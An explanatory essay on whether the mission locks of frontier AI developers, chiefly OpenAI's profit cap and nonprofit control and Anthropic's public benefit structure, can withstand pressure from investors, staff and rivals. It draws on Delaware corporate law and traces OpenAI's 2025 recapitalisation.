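# Whether the governance structures of AI companies can survive competition between many well-funded developers

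## The special structures of AI companies and what competition could do to them

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Two of them, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), have unusual legal structures. OpenAI's declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, recounts that the founders of both companies doubted that the profit motive would keep the risks of powerful AI in check. Each company therefore adopted a mission lock, a legal arrangement meant to stop investors or managers from abandoning its stated public purpose.

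A mission lock usually needs a mission guardian, a person or body with legal power to put the mission above investors' wishes. At OpenAI the guardian is a nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company. At Anthropic it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of its board. Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) describes Anthropic's structure as explicitly experimental. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that both companies face the same conflict because each raises billions of dollars from people who want profit, then lets self-appointed individuals decide how much of that profit to give up.

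Competition makes the conflict worse because a developer that forgoes profit, besides disappointing its investors, may lose money, staff and customers to well-funded rivals and fall behind the frontier as a result.

### Who controls an ordinary company

Delaware law governs both companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the shareholders of an ordinary company elect the directors, and the board directs the business and normally chooses the officers, including the chief executive. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can, with some exceptions, remove any director with or without cause. So shareholders can replace the board if a chief executive gives up more profit than they will accept, and the new board can replace the chief executive. Shareholders seldom have to do this, because everyone involved knows that they could.

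The same law also allows unusual arrangements. A company's charter may give one class of shares the right to elect its own directors, and only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. A founder can use such a class to let someone other than the investors choose some of the directors. Anthropic's trust holds shares of this kind.

*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that directors of an ordinary corporation must seek to maximise its long-term value for the stockholders, and may weigh other people's interests only as a means to that end. This duty leaves directors more discretion in daily business than it seems to, because under the business judgment rule courts do not second-guess decisions that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest. A board can therefore spend heavily on safety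 if it can connect the spending to long-run value. Directors have less discretion when control of the company is for sale. They must then pursue the highest price reasonably available, a rule that lawyers call *Revlon* after the 1986 case.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Anthropic is a PBC, and its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit, but gives none of the three priority.

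It also does not let the beneficiaries sue. Directors owe no duty to any member of the public on account of the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. For a company worth $100 billion, the threshold is $2 billion of stock before a listing and $2 million after it. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

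If a shareholder does reach court, directors have a safe harbour. The law deems a director to have satisfied her duties if her decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose one board delays a new model for six months of testing, at great cost, and another releases a similar model untested because a rival is about to launch. If both boards informed themselves and had no personal stake, the safe harbour probably protects both.

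The first substantial court ruling on these duties came in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*, a case about MPower, a PBC that lends to international students. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) sets out the facts. MPower was about to breach a debt covenant that required $17 million in cash, and a committee of independent directors accepted a rescue from two existing creditors. The creditors could convert about $109 million of debt into stock at $2.25 a share, which would raise their holding from about 25 per cent to about 85 per cent. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Holders of more than half the stock objected and demanded a vote, but MPower never held one. The court dismissed the suit, holding that the *Revlon* duty to seek the highest price does not apply to PBC directors and that the safe harbour covered the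 committee.

The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested and challenged only the financial side of its decision, and the ruling could still be appealed. Even so, a PBC board that wants to turn down money for the sake of its mission now has a court decision behind it. The same safe harbour would also protect a board that took the money, even if a shareholder sued to defend the mission. In May 2025, Not for Private Gain (2025), a group of legal scholars, campaigners and former OpenAI staff, told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that no court had enforced a Delaware PBC's public mission in a reported case. *Drakes Landing* does not change that, because its plaintiffs sued over money.

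PBC status, then, expands directors' discretion far more than it constrains them. How they use it depends on who appoints them and who can remove them. A PBC can also convert into a conventional company more easily than before, because in 2020 Delaware dropped the requirement that a supermajority of stockholders approve the conversion.

### OpenAI's original design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its "structure," as people later called it, consisted of three mechanisms with different purposes, and competition affects each differently.

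OpenAI introduced its profit cap in March 2019. It expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff (OpenAI, 2019), while its donors had given $130.5 million, according to the first letter from Not for Private Gain (2025), sent in April 2025. It therefore set up a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes with a limited return. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected later caps to be lower. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, cites a remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive, that the cap was in "single digits" by 2021.

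The cap had two purposes. One was to share a windfall. In an interview that the April letter's notes date to May 2019, Altman said that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that one group of investors should not own that. The other was to weaken OpenAI's incentive to "capture value without bound" and so risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous, as its *Planning for AGI and beyond* put it in 2023. Both purposes matter only if profits could realistically exceed the cap. That fits the dominant-developer assumption that one organisation would reach AGI well ahead of the rest and capture most of its value, although several companies could in principle each earn that much. The assumption was about how the race would end. OpenAI knew in 2019 that it had rivals, and Vice's *OpenAI's Mission to Benefit Humanity Now Includes Seeking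 Profit* relayed a report that the new subsidiary was an effort to compete with groups such as Google DeepMind. OpenAI gave up the cap in 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation now holds conventional equity alongside other stockholders.

Nonprofit control was meant to address another problem, the risk that investors would come to steer OpenAI. The nonprofit wholly owned the entity that managed the subsidiary, and the subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The nonprofit would also govern AGI once OpenAI had built it. Attorneys general could enforce the nonprofit's purpose, as they can for any charity. None of these arrangements requires a dominant developer. In 2015 Altman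 argued for starting the project because it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first", so the founders saw themselves as challengers. But control loses much of its value if the company falls behind, because the nonprofit would then have little say over how AGI turns out.

The third device was OpenAI's promise, in its 2018 Charter, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and wrote that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise suits a race with a clear leader. If five projects are within a few months of one another, it is unclear which one OpenAI should help, or whether standing aside for one would slow the others. OpenAI also left itself to judge which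 projects are value-aligned, and put off the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". The new principles that OpenAI issued in 2026 omit the promise, according to Euronews (2026).

### Four routes of pressure

Rivals have no vote in a company's governance. Their pressure arrives indirectly, by four routes.

Investors who dislike a mission lock can attach conditions to their money instead of trying to vote the lock down. Those conditions carry more weight when the investors could as easily fund a rival that offers ordinary shares. *Not for Private Gain* quotes an April 2025 court filing in which OpenAI said that investors in its latest rounds had insisted on being able to back out of some funding commitments, or get their money back with interest, if it failed to simplify its capital structure. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* puts the sum at stake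 at a reported $26.6 billion. The filing is not neutral evidence, because OpenAI had an interest in presenting its restructuring as necessary, but such terms would still be a real constraint.

**Staff who can leave.** In the same filing, OpenAI complained that every significant competitor could offer recruits conventional equity. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats employees and suppliers with large profit stakes ("superstakeholders") as a greater danger to the mission than shareholders, because the company cannot function without them. Its main example is OpenAI's board dismissing Altman in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. A share sale that closed the following February valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so the staff had a lot to lose. Whether money motivated them is speculation, as the chapter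 acknowledges; they may have trusted Altman or thought the board incompetent. Whatever their motives, the threat worked because Microsoft was ready to hire them. Microsoft also invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, which gave it several ways to put pressure on the board.

A company that holds back a model for further tests earns nothing from it in the meantime and may lose customers to a rival. The lost revenue leaves it less to spend on computing power for the next model. The April letter cites press reports that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for testing and had rushed safety tests to meet a release date. Those reports are evidence of schedule pressure, but they do not establish that customers would have left if OpenAI had waited.

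The **worse-rival argument** holds that restraint merely hands the lead to someone less careful. Altman made it in his remark about Google when OpenAI was being founded. The Charter contains a milder form, that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. In 2025 OpenAI made a similar case to the US government about China.

A stubborn enough guardian might resist pressure from investors, staff and customers. But the argument that a worse rival could win the race can persuade even a guardian who is wholly faithful to the mission. Suppose she believes the probability of catastrophe is 4 per cent if her company reaches AGI first and carefully, 6 per cent if it gets there first in haste, and 10 per cent if the rival wins. Suppose also that her company has a 60 per cent chance of being first if it hurries, and a 30 per cent chance if it is careful.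 The total risk is then 8.2 per cent with care (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10) and 7.6 per cent with haste (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10). On these invented numbers, a guardian with no shares and no loyalty except to humanity should vote for haste. Financial independence, which both OpenAI and Anthropic built into their structures, does not protect against this argument.

The argument depends on how dangerous she thinks the rival is. If she thinks it is only as dangerous as her own company in a hurry, at 6 per cent, the overall risk is 5.4 per cent with care and 6 per cent with haste. With a rival no more dangerous than that, care is the better choice whatever the odds of being first. The calculation also assumes that the rival's behaviour stays the same. If haste at her company makes the rival hurry too, and the rival's risk rises from 10 to 12 per cent, the overall risk with haste rises to 8.4 per cent and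 care is again the better choice. Not for Private Gain makes a related objection. OpenAI's legal duty to put humanity first is what most plausibly made it safer than its competitors, so a company that drops the duty to stay ahead gives up its best reason for wanting to be ahead.

### What it would mean for a structure to survive

People who disagree about whether these structures can last often have different things in mind by "survive".

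A structure may survive as a legal form, in that the company is still a PBC, the nonprofit or trust still exists, and the documents still grant it powers. This kind of survival is the easiest to check, but control of the company can change completely while the legal form stays the same. MPower is still a PBC with the same stated mission, although its rescue gave two creditors seven board seats and a veto over charter amendments.

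A stricter test is whether the guardian can still use its powers. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive in 2023, and did so. Within days he had returned, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. If a guardian can use a power only by wrecking the company, that power is still useful as a threat, but much less so than its wording suggests.

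Survival can also mean that the structure still changes how the company behaves. Founders wanted the structures for this purpose, but it is the hardest kind of survival to establish, because nobody can observe the same company at the same moment without its trust or nonprofit. A guardian who never uses a veto may be powerless, or may be so effective that managers never propose anything she would reject. A company may also hold back a dangerous model because its founders are cautious or its lawyers are nervous, rather than because of its structure. The closest available test is to compare companies with and without mission locks at moments when safety required both to give something up.

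## The case that the capped-profit structure suited a single leading developer

OpenAI dropped its profit cap in 2025, and Sam Altman gave competition as a reason. His explanation is part of one sentence in a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published on 5 May.

Altman wrote that when OpenAI started, nobody there had a detailed plan or foresaw products or a need for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Many people pictured AGI as an oracle that would advise scientists and presidents, and many around OpenAI thought that AI belonged with "a few trusted people". By 2025 Altman wanted to give the tools to everyone, which he called "democratic AI". That would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually cost trillions, and OpenAI already had to limit how much its customers used.

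Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI's capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did in "a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

Altman's statement about the capped-profit structure concerns how investors earn their return, not whether the nonprofit should keep control. The nonprofit would continue to control the for-profit company, he wrote in the same letter, and "That will not change." He explained that decision separately, citing conversations with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. He also did not claim that a company facing rivals must give up its mission. OpenAI's for-profit arm would keep the same mission and become a public benefit corporation, a form he called standard among AGI labs, naming Anthropic and Elon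 Musk's xAI. His statement therefore does not support the much broader claim that mission locks in general cannot survive competition.

### The argument in four steps

Altman stated a conclusion and left out most of the reasoning. With help from OpenAI's other statements, the full argument seems to be this:

1. A profit cap exists to redistribute a windfall of the size that a monopolist might earn.
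2. When several companies build AGI, rivalry shrinks the windfall that any one of them can earn.
3. A company with a cap raises money on worse terms than rivals without one.
4. A company that falls behind for lack of money cannot serve its mission.

If all four hold, a cap in a crowded field gives the public little and costs the mission a lot.

The claim about the cap's purpose is well supported, since in 2019 OpenAI expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

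Competition ordinarily shrinks the windfall, because customers who can switch suppliers push prices down towards costs and keep more of the value. But each company's windfall depends on the size of the market as well as its share. A fifth of a $10 trillion market is worth as much as all of a $2 trillion one. Altman did not estimate the size of the market or each company's share.

There is more evidence about fundraising, though most of it comes from OpenAI. In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had estimated in 2019 that building AGI would take about $10 billion, and that major companies were now investing hundreds of billions. It said investors wanted to back it but, at that scale, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". According to Obsolete, a newsletter that obtained a letter from OpenAI's lawyers to California's attorney general dated 15 May 2025, the lawyers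 wrote that many potential investors in recent rounds had declined to invest because of OpenAI's unusual governance.

The lawyers' account is compatible with Bloomberg's earlier report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, although Obsolete describes the two as contradictory. Some investors can stay away while others offer more than the company will accept. But if the round was oversubscribed, OpenAI got the money it sought, and the refusals at most left it with a worse price. The lawyers also complained about governance as a whole, so their letter does not show how many investors objected to the cap and how many to the nonprofit's power over the company.

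The link between leading the field and serving the mission is the weakest of the four. After the restructuring, OpenAI summarised a conversation in which Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that access to capital could decide whether "you are driving a lot of this technological change" or are just one of the companies involved. But OpenAI's Charter, as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work "aids others to achieve this outcome", so OpenAI could fall behind and still fulfil its mission. In his letter, Altman avoids this problem by describing the mission largely as supplying AI to everyone, which requires enormous data centres whether or not the company leads the field. In 2019, however, OpenAI planned to concentrate on developing new technologies, "not commercial products", so part of its need for capital comes from this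 change of purpose.

### Whether a cap costs investors anything

A profit cap takes money from investors only if their returns exceed it. If competition has made such returns unlikely, investors should hardly mind the cap, and removing it should not raise much money. Investors who object strongly to the cap must therefore think such returns are still possible, in which case the public stands to lose money if the cap is removed.

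Even a cap that is unlikely to be reached can greatly reduce the value of a stake, because investors pay in advance for outcomes that may never happen. Suppose an investor puts in $10 million under a hundredfold cap, which limits her return to $1 billion. She sees a 99 per cent chance that her stake will pay $20 million and a 1 per cent chance that it will pay $10 billion. Without the cap, her expected payout is about $120 million (0.99 × $20 million + 0.01 × $10 billion). With the cap it is about $30 million, so a limit that applies in only one case out of a hundred removes three-quarters of the stake's expected value.

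Rivals can change this calculation in two ways. If they shrink the best outcome from $10 billion to $1 billion, the stake is worth about $30 million with or without the cap, so she has no reason to want the cap removed. If they leave the best outcome at $10 billion but cut her chance of it to one in 500, the stake is worth about $40 million uncapped and $22 million capped, so she still has a strong reason to object to the cap.

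Altman's argument works only if competition makes a windfall less likely for each company but still huge for whichever company wins. But then the cap still has a purpose, because the winner's investors would collect the kind of fortune that OpenAI in 2019 wanted to share. By removing the cap, the nonprofit would give up a chance at a very large sum, though a smaller chance than it would have with less competition.

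Investors could also dislike the cap for reasons that have little to do with a monopoly. For example, later investors, unlike the first backers, had their returns capped at single-digit multiples of their investment. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not among the first backers. An investor who bought in at a valuation of $157 billion with a hypothetical sixfold cap would reach it at a valuation of $942 billion, assuming no dilution. That would be a very good return, but the company would be worth far less than one that dominated the future economy.

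Complexity is another possible reason for abandoning the capped-profit structure. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* explains that OpenAI's backers held rights to a share of profits instead of ordinary shares. Such rights are harder to price and resell, particularly when each investor has negotiated a different limit. Some investors may have wanted a simpler instrument more than a larger payout. But OpenAI could have offered them a standard share with a standard cap, and neither the December 2024 announcement nor Altman's letter explains why that would not have been enough.

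### When a hundredfold cap binds

A company need not dominate the world for an investor to reach a hundredfold cap on returns. If an investor buys 1 per cent of a company for $10 million, the whole company is valued at $1 billion. Later rounds issue new shares and dilute her stake to 0.5 per cent. Her return is capped at $1 billion, and her stake reaches that value when the company is worth $200 billion.

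OpenAI passed that level in early 2025. *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (Beaty, 2024) put its value at $157 billion in October 2024. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) put it at $260 billion before up to $40 billion of new investment, which explains the $300 billion figure in *OpenAI's big reversal on its planned restructuring* (Oreskovic, May 2025). The stakes that OpenAI published in October 2025 imply a valuation of about $500 billion. The last two valuations in the table below come from NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. The table keeps the imaginary investor's stake at 0.5 per cent throughout, which overstates her later gains because further funding rounds would have diluted it again.

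| Date | OpenAI's valuation | Value of a 0.5% stake without a cap | Multiple of the $10 million invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $157 billion | $785 million | 78.5 |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | $1.5 billion | 150 |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $2.5 billion | 250 |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | $4.26 billion | 426 |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $6.25 billion | 625 |

The cap limited what OpenAI paid out, whereas a valuation applies the price of the newest shares to the whole company. A high valuation therefore does not mean that any investor has received a hundred times her money, since a company can be worth a trillion dollars on paper and distribute nothing. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) notes that Anthropic had yet to turn an annual profit when it filed for its stock market listing, although reports at the time put its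 possible value at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion.

Valuation still matters to a capped investor who wants to sell, because no sensible buyer would pay more than $1 billion for a stake that can never pay out more than that. In the last row, the cap would therefore reduce her sale price by more than $5 billion before OpenAI had distributed any profit.

The valuations are also evidence against the idea that competition had made returns too small for a cap to matter. In November 2026 OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion, and NDTV relayed a report that prospective buyers were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion for Anthropic. Two direct competitors could each be worth several times the level at which the example reaches its limit. Both valuations may be wrong, and both had fallen short of earlier hopes amid a slump in AI stocks. Altman could not have known these figures when he wrote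 in May 2025, but OpenAI was already worth $300 billion by then.

OpenAI's first round of 2019 raised a little over $100 million, so a hundredfold cap allowed its investors roughly $10 billion in total, or about 2 per cent of OpenAI's value in October 2025. How much would be left for the nonprofit depended mainly on the caps on later, much larger investments, which OpenAI has never published. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI has not acknowledged. At that rate a cap doubles about every four years, and an investor whose stake grows more slowly never catches up with it. Musk, a co-founder who sued OpenAI over its turn to profit, was asked at the 2026 trial whether capped profits kept OpenAI a nonprofit, and replied that it "depends on how high the cap is", as Fortune (2026) reported. The jury sided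 with OpenAI, whose lawyers argued, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), that he had sued too late.

### How investors got the cap removed

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. Transformer reports that the company would have had to repay the money with 9 per cent interest, about $7.8 billion in total, if it had not changed its structure within two years.

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would swap its existing interest for shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The plan would have ended both the profit cap and nonprofit control. OpenAI complained that its existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".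 A main purpose of the 2019 design had been to keep investors' interests out of the board's decisions.

SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, signed the largest of the conditional deals on 31 March 2025. It agreed to invest up to $40 billion, some of it on behalf of co-investors, with $10 billion due in April and $30 billion in December. The December payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI had not completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year or, in some circumstances, early 2026. A waterfall is the set of rules for who receives a company's profits, in what order and up to what limit. OpenAI thus stood to lose $20 billion from SoftBank and to repay $6.6 billion it had already raised, which together make up the reported $26.6 billion.

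SoftBank's published condition covers the division of profits and does not mention nonprofit control. This mattered on 5 May, when OpenAI dropped its plan to free the company from nonprofit control but went ahead with ending the cap. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* pointed out that a public benefit corporation does not limit investors' earnings, so the revised plan would still let OpenAI keep the money. According to Obsolete, SoftBank's finance chief told analysts that "nothing has really changed" from his company's point of view.

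Microsoft still had to agree. According to The Decoder, it had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and had reportedly claimed about 49 per cent of OpenAI's profits. The two companies reached a provisional agreement only in September, and OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation received 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft about 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent, worth about $235 billion. Excluding the most recent funding rounds, Microsoft's share had been 32.5 per cent, according to Capital Brief.

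Microsoft did well from the restructuring even though its percentage stake in OpenAI fell. Its new stake was worth about ten times what it had invested, more than any single-digit cap on returns would have allowed. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, until 2032. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that OpenAI committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, while Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

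SoftBank then paid in full, although the nonprofit still controlled OpenAI. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) reports that the firm made its own part of the second payment on 26 December, bringing its stake to about 11 per cent.

### What the nonprofit received for the cap

Before OpenAI's restructuring, the nonprofit held about 2 per cent of the equity and the right to all profits above the caps, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Afterwards it held 26 per cent and a warrant entitling it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. These terms were far better for the nonprofit than those under discussion in January 2025, when the press reported a stake worth about $30 billion.

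Whether 26 per cent was a fair price depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. A simplified example assumes that the old caps allowed investors and staff a total of $500 billion, and leaves out the nonprofit's 2 per cent and its warrant. If OpenAI eventually pays out $400 billion, the nonprofit gets nothing under the caps and $104 billion as an ordinary shareholder. If OpenAI pays out $2 trillion, the nonprofit gets $1.5 trillion under the caps and $520 billion as a shareholder. The caps are better for the nonprofit only if the total payout exceeds about $676 billion.

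This is the best defence of Altman's sentence. A nonprofit should want everything above the cap if it expects to own the one dominant AGI company, but a share of ordinary profits if it expects many competing companies, because profits may then never exceed the cap. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board, made a similar point in *Built to benefit everyone* when he said that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

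The defence still needs a figure for the caps, because without one nobody outside OpenAI can check the exchange. Estimates of what the nonprofit owned vary widely. Valuation experts who spoke to Transformer in 2024 could not tell whether it was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a programme on nonprofit law at UCLA, inferred from a tax filing that it was probably entitled to at most half of future profits. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, put the nonprofit's loss above $250 billion and thought that more than $500 billion was plausible. If the company was worth $500 billion and the nonprofit received $130 billion, a loss of $250 billion would mean that it had owned about three-quarters of the value. That is hard to reconcile with Chan Loui's inference, and thezvi leaves the full calculation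 to others.

### Competition or bargaining power

Competition alone is a poor explanation for OpenAI's plan to end its profit cap. OpenAI had powerful rivals in 2019 and still found investors who accepted a cap. Rivalry also cannot explain why, between December 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI kept that plan but dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, since competition had not eased in those five months.

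Bargaining power explains the pattern better. SoftBank could withhold $20 billion, and it made that money conditional on how profits were divided. Microsoft could delay or block the whole deal, and it received uncapped stock and a large cloud contract. The attorneys general could block the restructuring, and OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge after talking to them. The nonprofit's claim to profits above the cap had a weaker defender in the nonprofit's own board, which also wanted the company to raise money. Chan Loui had warned in 2024 that the directors were widely thought to be friendly to Altman.

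Competition probably gave investors more bargaining power. If there is only one serious developer, an investor who wants a stake in AGI must accept its terms or go without. With several, she can buy ordinary shares in another. This supports a version of Altman's claim, though not one he made, in which a dominant developer can keep a profit cap because investors have no alternative, whatever the size of the windfall.

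Scale would also have put pressure on the cap. A lone developer that needed hundreds of billions of dollars would still have to compete for that money with property, government bonds and other technology companies, and its investors could demand a great deal in return. The effects of scale and rivalry are hard to separate, because OpenAI needs so much money partly to keep up with rivals that spend as much. After the change, SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) announced another $30 billion in February 2026, and OpenAI's March round reached $122 billion. That fits the claim that ordinary stock attracts capital, but investors' enthusiasm for AI was rising anyway. When that enthusiasm cooled in the autumn, OpenAI had to cut a planned round from at least $30 billion to at most $20 billion, even though the cap was gone.

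The warrant suggests that OpenAI, too, still considered the windfall possible. Tenfold growth from the October 2025 valuation would make the company worth about $5 trillion, even if it issued no new shares. The Foundation's advisers and directors thought that outcome likely enough to negotiate over, six months after Altman had written that the number of competitors made the cap obsolete.

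## The case that a crowded field makes nonprofit control more necessary

OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have ended nonprofit control along with the profit cap. In April 2025 the open letter Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. Fortune counted more than 30 experts behind the letter, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and nine former OpenAI employees. The signatories agreed that nonprofit control puts OpenAI at some disadvantage against its rivals. They argued that OpenAI's founders accepted this on purpose, because they expected a commercial race to build AGI and wanted a legal duty to the public that would hold during it.

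### Why the founders expected this pressure

In 2015 Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI company and the only major one that said it was trying to build AGI. According to Not for Private Gain, OpenAI's founders wanted to compete with Google because whoever builds AGI has the most say over how safe it is. They also knew that the desire to win could override their mission, so they chose a nonprofit to prevent that. When OpenAI took investors' money in 2019, it said it was committed to its mission "regardless of how the world evolves". Not for Private Gain concludes that OpenAI should not discard the nonprofit structure "under the very sort of pressure it was implemented to address".

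This is a good argument against citing rivalry alone. A company that adopts nonprofit control because it expects competitive pressure cannot later cite that pressure as its reason for abandoning the control. It can, however, point to a cost it did not foresee, as OpenAI did. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a 15 May letter from its lawyers answering a similar petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, contains the fullest version of this argument. The lawyers listed what rivals had to spend: more than $12 billion raised by Musk's xAI, up to $65 billion that Meta planned to spend that year, and $75 billion at Google. They argued that if OpenAI could not compete for money, AGI might end up with a few companies that have no charitable mission.

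The signatories replied that OpenAI had not explained why simplifying its shares required ending nonprofit control. OpenAI had also complained that the board could not consider investors' interests. The signatories answered that the board could already consider them whenever that helped the mission, but could not put them ahead of the mission. They suspected that OpenAI wanted to be free to do so.

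Later events support this point, since SoftBank paid in full even though the nonprofit stayed in control. But in October 2025 investors accepted a weaker form of nonprofit control than OpenAI had before, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted the original form.

The signatories also denied that OpenAI has to win. They quoted Greg Brockman, its president, as saying in 2019 that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" but for AGI to go well. If OpenAI feared that a Chinese company would build AGI first, they wrote, it could give its computing power, staff and technology to another American developer or to the government. OpenAI's board has never come close to doing this, and the staff and investors would fight it. But the suggestion follows from the Charter's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival, and it shows how much a board might have to give up if it took the mission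 literally.

### Control as a charitable asset

The legal argument rests on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case. The court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Unlike the board of an ordinary company, which may sell almost anything for a good enough price, a charity's board must also ask whether the sale serves the charity's particular purpose. The signatories argued that a decision that clearly threatens that purpose is not binding, even if disinterested directors approve it.

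OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The signatories argued that power over a leading AGI developer serves this purpose better than any sum of money, because the nonprofit could not use the money to buy comparable power elsewhere. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pursue other good causes.

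The comparison with the Manhattan Project makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the Manhattan Project had no close rival. If OpenAI is one of five developers of similar strength, control lets the nonprofit decide how one of them behaves, while $100 billion could pay for safety research that all five might use. On this view, a crowded field makes control less valuable relative to money. The signatories' best answer is that a controlling board can stop a dangerous release, which research grants cannot do. They could also point out that the December plan did not offer to spend the money on AGI safety.

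The attorneys general negotiated instead of suing, so no court decided the question. Delaware's attorney general later said that OpenAI decided in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control partly because the attorneys general had prompted it to.

A week after OpenAI announced that decision, the campaigners warned that "control" could mean very little. The nonprofit had managed the whole business until then, which a shareholder that only elects directors does not do. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the mission against shareholders' interests, whoever appointed them. Not for Private Gain (2025) describes a case in which the nonprofit dismisses a director for deciding that the balance favours profit. Her successor would have the same legal duty and might have to make the same choice. The campaigners therefore wanted the company's charter to put the mission first.

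### What California and Delaware secured

Delaware's attorney general opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under state law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced the next day that it would not object to the restructuring.

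The Foundation's power over the company comes from its Class N shares. Under the memorandum published by the California Department of Justice (2025), while the Foundation holds these shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create other shares that carry a vote on directors.

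Class N is separate from the Foundation's 26 per cent of the ordinary stock. The Foundation could sell all of its ordinary stock and still control the board, as Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, an opinion article written with Orson Aguilar. Bracy and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups.

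Selling shares would make it harder for the Foundation to protect its directors, though. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 per cent against a removal, the holders of about 90 per cent of the remaining stock must support it. If the Foundation sold down to 10 per cent, about 74 per cent of the rest would be enough. The Foundation would still appoint the replacement, so investors could remove a director they disliked but could not choose the successor.

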